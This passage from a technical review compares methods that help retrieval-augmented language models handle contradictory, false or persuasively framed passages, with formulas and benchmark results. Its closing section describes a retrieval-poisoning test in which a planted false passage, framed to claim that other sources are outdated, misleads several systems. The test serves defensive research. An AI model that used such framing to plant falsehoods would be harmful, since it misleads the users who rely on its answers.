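A developer can change the passages before the model reads them, change how the model works through them, or change what kind of answer it may give. Remedies of each kind have improved results on contradictory facts, but researchers have rarely tested them on framing. Some remedies also slow the system down or leave many of users' questions unanswered.

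### Removing copies

Deleting exact copies costs almost nothing, but a filter also has to recognise reworded ones. One simple method divides the number of distinct words that two passages share by the number that appear in either:

overlap(A, B) = words in both / words in at least one

A filter that removed one passage from every pair with a word overlap above 0.7 could delete the contrary chamomile passage and keep the hedged one, which describes the same trial as the plain passage. The plain and contrary passages share 18 of 23 words (0.78), while the plain and hedged passages share only 17 of 30 (0.57). A filter based on embeddings would have the same weakness.

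An entailment classifier can protect the contrary passage if the filter keeps every pair that the classifier marks as contradictory. But the filter may still delete a second trial as a copy because it got the same result as the first, which would lose real corroboration. Reranking for diversity and training a model to discount repetition carry a similar risk.

### Weighting sources

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a simple way to favour trusted publishers in health searches. The system retrieves three times as many passages as it needs, then multiplies each similarity score by a number for the type of source:

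score(q, d) = similarity(q, d) × reliability(source type of d)

The reliability score is 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The researchers assumed these values for health sources rather than learning them from data, and they do not claim that the values are optimal.

Passages on the same topic tend to have close similarity scores, so the source type can largely determine the ranking. If the crowd passage (similarity 0.86) comes from a blog and the contrary passage (0.83) from a journal, their new scores are 0.43 and 0.79. Any journal passage with a similarity above 0.45 would rank above the blog passage, and in Kwon's test with one small encoder, even an unrelated sentence scored 0.52. Reranking only the most similar passages limits the risk of promoting irrelevant text,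 at least in a large collection with plenty of relevant text.

Someone also has to classify the sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that covers about 8,000 domains, and excluded unrated domains from its credibility scores. A search system that did the same would lose every new or specialist site that nobody had rated. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between coverage and trust, since a service can trust a curated collection but can't expect it to cover every question.

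Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, avoid a hand-made list by estimating reliability from agreement. Their system, RA-RAG, has the model answer each question once per source, using only that source's documents. It then picks the answer u with the most weighted votes:

votes(u) = Σ vᵢ × 1[ answer from source i = u ]

RA-RAG gives each source i a voting weight vᵢ, which starts at 1. It takes a weighted vote on the sources' answers to a set of checking questions and records wᵢ, the share of source i's answers that matched the winning answer. It then sets vᵢ = N × wᵢ − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle. Hwang and colleagues report that RA-RAG consistently beat other methods when sources differed in reliability.

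This method can fail when sources copy one another. Suppose three of five websites copy one another and give the same wrong answers to half the questions, while the other two are always right. The copiers win every disputed question three to two, so each gets w = 1 and v = 4. The accurate sites match the winning answer half the time, so each gets w = 0.5 and v = 1.5. In the next round the copiers win disputed questions by 12 to 3, which makes their errors harder to correct.

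### Splitting passages into claims

A more detailed remedy is to separate the claims in each passage and record each claim's source and certainty. The record for the five chamomile passages would look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Stated certainty | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea drinkers fell asleep nine minutes sooner | Trial of 120 adults | Definite in three passages, "may" and "possibly" in one | Plain, copy, crowd, hedged |
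| Tea drinkers fell asleep no sooner | Trial of 140 adults | Definite | Contrary |
| Millions know that the tea works | None | Definite | Crowd |

The appeal to popularity is now a separate claim, so the system can drop it without losing the trial result. The hedge has its own column, and the four reports of the same trial share a row.

*MIRAGE* (2026) scores claims mainly by how many independent passages support them. A claim with n supporters gets ln(1 + n), so the first supporter adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. Moving from the least to the most trusted web domain adds at most 0.35. The aim is to stop trust in a domain from overriding agreement between sources, but 0.35 is more than a third supporter adds. The score also depends on recognising which supporters are independent. Counting all four reports of the first trial would give the claim that the tea works 1.61, against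 0.69 for the contrary claim, whereas counting trials would give each claim 0.69.

Extraction can also lose the information it is meant to preserve. A developer might ask a model to rewrite each passage neutrally, which would properly remove "Millions already know". But the model could easily treat "may" and "possibly" as matters of style too, and rewrite the hedged passage as "People fell asleep about nine minutes sooner." Belem and colleagues found that instructions to preserve certainty only partly prevent this. A safer design copies the hedge word for word and keeps a link to the original sentence so a later step can check it.

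### Detect, classify, resolve, generate

ConflictRAG, the system by Wang and colleagues that sends only doubtful pairs of passages to a language model, classifies each conflict it detects as factual, temporal or opinion-based, and resolves each type differently. For a temporal conflict, it favours the latest source and mentions the change. For a conflict of opinion, it presents every view with its source.

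For a factual conflict, a language model scores each passage on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. The system gives more weight to criteria on which the passages differ. If passage i has a share pᵢⱼ of the total score on criterion j, and there are m passages, then

Eⱼ = −(1 / ln m) × Σ pᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ

weight of j = (1 − Eⱼ) / Σ (1 − Eₖ)

For example, if two passages are equally recent, E is 1 and recency gets no weight. If their authority scores are 0.9 and 0.3, E is 0.81 and authority gets some weight. The formula measures how well a criterion separates the passages, not how well it predicts the truth, so a page that successfully fakes authority can increase authority's influence on the result. In 200 factual cases, this method matched people's choice of the correct source 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a language model that simply picked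 one.

In the last step, GPT-4o mini writes an answer that names its sources and notes any conflict. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions. The middle column is for the same model given a single prompt to find, classify and resolve conflicts step by step.

| Questions | Ordinary RAG | One detailed prompt | ConflictRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictQA | 49.2 | 63.1 | 68.9 |
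| Natural Questions with added conflicts | 53.4 | 65.3 | 71.4 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 46.8 | 60.5 | 65.8 |

Most of ConflictRAG's gain over ordinary RAG came from the prompt alone. A language model judged the answers and may have scored ConflictRAG higher for its structured format, since removing the conflict notes lowered its scores by 2.2 to 2.5 points. Opinion conflicts remained the hardest type, with 60.4% correct. The system also compares the model's answers with and without the retrieved passages, and follows the passages whenever the two differ. This helps when the model is out of date, but not when every retrieved passage is false.

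### Conflict signals for the model

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, present TCR, a method that needs less computation. They trained one encoder to place statements on the same subject close together, and a second to separate statements that contradict each other. The encoders produce scores for relevance and factual consistency, and a third score estimates whether the model can answer without the retrieved text. A small network turns these scores into extra inputs that the model receives before the prompt. TCR adds 0.3% more parameters, and the model generates text at 94% of its normal speed.

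Astute RAG has the model write down what it knows, groups that text with the retrieved passages, and answers from the most reliable group. Using Llama 3 8B and one web page per question, it answered 51.2% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 54.8% for TCR. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap was 0.2 points.

The claim that TCR resists misleading passages is harder to assess. Ye and colleagues report that TCR reduced errors from misleading passages by 29.3 points. But in one of the main tests, TCR scored 61.9 and ordinary prompting 19.5 on the measure they use, which they label "lower is better", so either the label or the claim must be wrong. The formula for factual consistency also compares the passage with the question, even though most questions assert nothing that a passage could contradict.

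### One model per document

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes MADAM-RAG, a system that gives each document to a separate copy of the model. Each copy answers from its own document, and another model call, the aggregator, summarises the answers and explains the differences. The copies then read the summary and may revise their answers. This repeats until no copy changes its answer, for at most three rounds.

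This design stops a well-supported answer from hiding a rare one at the start. This helps when a question has several right answers, as with the birth year of "Michael Jordan", who could be the basketball player or the professor. The researchers built a test called RAMDocs with 500 ambiguous questions, adding irrelevant documents and documents with a false name or date swapped in. To pass, a response had to include every right answer and no false one. The table gives the percentage of responses that passed on this test and two existing ones.

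| Test | Llama 3.3 70B, one prompt | Llama 3.3 70B, MADAM-RAG | GPT-4o mini, one prompt | GPT-4o mini, MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEval (false passages) | 27.3 | 43.1 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| AmbigDocs (ambiguous questions) | 54.2 | 58.2 | 51.5 | 63.0 |
| RAMDocs (both, plus irrelevant text) | 32.6 | 34.4 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

The gains nearly disappeared when the problems occurred together. Copies would probably still cause trouble, because the aggregator would receive four answers in favour of chamomile tea and one against.

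With n documents and three rounds, the debate can take 3 × (n + 1) model calls, or 18 for five documents and 33 for ten. It may also end without a conclusion. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) rebuilt MADAM-RAG with GPT-5 mini and tested it on 921 factual questions with ten passages each, none of them planted. MADAM-RAG answered 56.6% correctly, compared with 92.0% for ordinary RAG with the same model. In 29.6% of cases it offered several answers without choosing, and in 11.7% it gave no definite answer. These results may underestimate the method's accuracy, because Korn's debaters read one another's full replies instead of a summary, and the original study used different models.

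### Training a model to show its reasoning

A single model can also learn to examine the documents one by one. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to write a "trace" before answering. In the trace, the model first marks each document as supporting an answer, partly supporting it or irrelevant, notes its key fact and roughly labels the quality of its source. It then names the type of conflict, using the five categories from Cattan and colleagues. Finally, it answers with citations, or declines if the evidence is insufficient.

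The training set had 943 examples, including those used for validation. A separate test had 736 questions, 128 of which came with documents that could not support an answer. The untrained models' F1 for refusing to answer was at most 0.429, while every trained model reached at least 0.826. Training the models on the answers without the traces worked less well.

Correct answers did not become reliably more common. The share of responses that adopted the right answer rose in 7 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, about what would be expected by chance. With a 40-word prompt, it fell from 75.7% to 68.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 70.0% to 62.7% for Mistral 7B, perhaps because the models declined some questions they could have answered. For two of the models, outputs were also about ten times as long as those of versions trained on answers alone. The test checks only whether the supplied documents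 support an answer, so a false answer backed by a convincing planted document could pass.

### A prior on the context

ConflictRAG follows the passages when they contradict the model, and other systems follow the model's memory. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that any fixed rule of this kind fails somewhere. They give a system 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a share π of contexts is right, a fixed rule has the average score

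S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0)

where S(1) is its score with right contexts and S(0) its score with wrong ones. For example, a rule that scores 70 per 100 questions with right contexts and −60 with wrong ones averages 57 when 90% of contexts are right and −27.5 when 25% are. Someone who knows π can choose the best rule for each setting, and so never does worse than a fixed one.

The size of the disagreement between the model and the context can't replace π. AdaCAD compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the context, and the more they differ, the more strongly it pushes the answer towards the context. But the difference is the same whether the model or the context is right. In 267 cases where Llama 3.1 8B knew the answer and the context was wrong, it answered wrongly 19.9% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 69.7% with AdaCAD.

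To test the argument, Pham and Tran built GRACE, a benchmark that asks each question with four versions of the context. The contexts are sets of linked facts from Wikidata, a public database. The "clean" version has the facts that lead to the right answer, "broken" lacks one of those facts, "wrong branch" has a false answer in place of the right one, and "competing" has both answers. The model's answer without any context is the same for all four, so any change in the score must come from the context.

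One system first has the model write notes on what it learned in training about the facts in the context. It does this six times, because a model tends to repeat what it has learned and vary what it guesses. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true and attaches a matching hedge. The model then uses the notes and the context to write an answer that separates the context's claims from what the model learned in training and explains whether they agree.

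If the user needs a single answer, a classifier gives each candidate a probability P(a). The system then adjusts the candidates that came from the context:

logit P′(a) = logit P(a) + logit π − logit π₀, where logit p = ln [ p / (1 − p) ]

Here π₀ is 0.25, the share of clean contexts in the classifier's training data, and π is the user's estimate of that share in the current collection. The adjustment is the prior term of the log-odds standard, applied to the reliability of the context. Suppose an answer from the context starts with a probability of 0.5. If the user believes that 75% of contexts are clean, the log-odds rise by ln 3 + ln 3 = 2.20 and the probability becomes 0.90. If the user believes that 10% are clean, the probability becomes 0.25. The system abstains when no candidate exceeds 0.5.

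The table gives the number of right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions on GRACE.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Two voices and a prior | 45.3 | 35.0 |
| Most consistent of several answers | 29.4 | 26.5 |
| Ordinary prompt | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Astute RAG | 21.7 | 10.1 |
| TCR | – | 17.0 |

Given only wrong contexts, the new system scored 17.9 with the Qwen model, compared with −63.9 for the ordinary prompt. Most of the improvement depends on the notes, since removing them lowered scores by 21.7 points with Qwen and 14.4 with Llama.

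Pham and Tran obtained these results on the data they used to develop the system, with π set to the true share, which a real developer would have to guess. They also preregistered hypotheses and tested the system on new data. On ClashEval, where 89% of documents contain an altered fact, the system scored −29.1 with Llama. That was 11.1 points better than an ordinary prompt, but refusing every question would have scored 0. The classifier, trained on database facts, was overconfident on ordinary passages, giving an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, where the Qwen model was weak, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt.

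### Refusing, presenting both sides and naming sources

Whether to refuse depends on what a mistake costs. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k, a system with probability q of being right should answer when q − k(1 − q) > 0, that is, when

q > k / (1 + k)

With k = 1, the threshold is 0.5, the value Pham and Tran use. If a wrong dose is nine times as bad as a right one is good (k = 9), the threshold rises to 0.9. The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. A score that rewards caution can also favour a system that is rarely useful. On ClashEval, a method that has the model write its own passage scored −9.5, better than the two-voiced system, largely because it abstained on 62% of questions. On the unaltered documents, it scored 53.9 points lower than that system.

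Presenting both sides avoids a refusal and still warns the reader that the sources conflict. It is the right answer for the two chamomile trials, which are about equally strong. If ten good trials had found no benefit and one poor trial had found some, giving each side one sentence would make a settled question look open. A fair answer has to report the weight of evidence as well as the positions. In a related failure, Korn's version of MADAM-RAG often gave several answers to factual questions when nobody had planted a false passage.

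Attribution helps readers more than it improves the model's answers. When Wang and colleagues removed the conflict notes from ConflictRAG, correctness fell by only 1.3 points, but the transparency rating fell from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. An answer that begins "In one trial of 120 adults" limits the claim to the people in the trial and lets the reader look it up. Attribution can't make a bad source reliable, and "according to a health website" may give a claim authority it doesn't deserve.

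### Comparing the costs

The methods ran on different models and questions, so the table compares kinds of cost more reliably than their size.

| Remedy | Extra work | Effect on correct answers | What decides whom to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability weighting | Almost none per question | Can hide relevant pages from low-rated or unknown sources | Someone's ratings |
| RA-RAG | One answer per source consulted, plus checking questions beforehand | Can fail when sources share errors | Agreement between sources |
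| ConflictRAG | $0.026 per question for detection | 5 to 6 points above a detailed prompt | A model's scores for authority, date and other criteria |
| TCR | Training, and about 6% slower writing | 0.2 to 3.6 points above the best rival in one test, 10.5 below an ordinary prompt on GRACE | Learned conflict scores |
| MADAM-RAG | Up to 33 calls for ten documents | 1.8 to 19.2 points above one prompt, but 35 below it in Korn's version | Debate between copies of the model |
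| Trained traces | Training, and much longer outputs | No consistent change | The model's verdict on each document |
| Two voices and a prior | At least eight calls, 5 to 6 seconds | Large gains on GRACE, losses where the model knows little | The user's estimate of how often the context is right |

All of these methods require a judgement about what to trust. Replacing a list of publishers with a model's ratings makes that judgement hard for users to inspect. Using a second source that the developer already knows is reliable, like the staff directory in Kwon's experiment, is more effective and takes fewer resources, but few subjects have one.

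### Remedies tested on framed text

The tests of RA-RAG, ConflictRAG, TCR and the two-voiced system used contradictory, false or ambiguous information, as did the original tests of MADAM-RAG. Mishra and colleagues included conflicting opinions from real web pages. None of these experiments changed the framing while keeping the facts the same, so they can't show whether the remedies reduce the influence of selective emphasis or appeals to popularity.

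Korn comes closest. For each question, he planted one false passage, written in two versions that gave the same wrong answer. The plain version just stated the answer. The framed version opened with the question, then claimed that many sources were outdated and that the latest data confirmed the false answer. He tested four systems, all using GPT-5 mini: ordinary RAG, MADAM-RAG, a system that can search repeatedly, and a "recursive" one that writes code to sort through about 2,600 passages.

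The first two columns of figures give the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the false passage reached the system, counting only questions the system could otherwise answer. The third gives incorrect responses to the framed version as a percentage of all 921 questions.

| System | Plain false passage | Framed false passage | Incorrect responses, framed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 49.3 | 81.9 | 72.5 |
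| Repeated search | 14.9 | 43.8 | 29.3 |
| Recursive reading | 16.1 | 24.4 | 29.2 |
| MADAM-RAG | 44.7 | 45.5 | 1.5 |

Repeated search took a median of 11.0 seconds per question, compared with 6.4 for ordinary RAG. It resisted a plain contradiction well, but framing nearly tripled its failure rate. Recursive reading was more resistant but took 79.5 seconds. Part of its advantage may come from having thousands of accurate passages to compare with the false one.

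Framing made almost no difference to MADAM-RAG, but its attack success rate is misleading. Only 14 of its 921 responses were incorrect, so most of the attacks counted as successful must have produced answers that gave both versions or reached no conclusion. The debate may have removed the persuasive wording before the final answer, since none of the 14 incorrect responses repeated the attack's typical phrases, compared with 34% of ordinary RAG's incorrect responses.

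The framed and plain passages also differed in more than tone. The framed one began with the question, an edit that raised win rates in ConflictingQA, and made a false claim about the age of other sources. A system could counter that claim by checking dates, but date checks would not help against a passage that reports a true result and plays down its limits.
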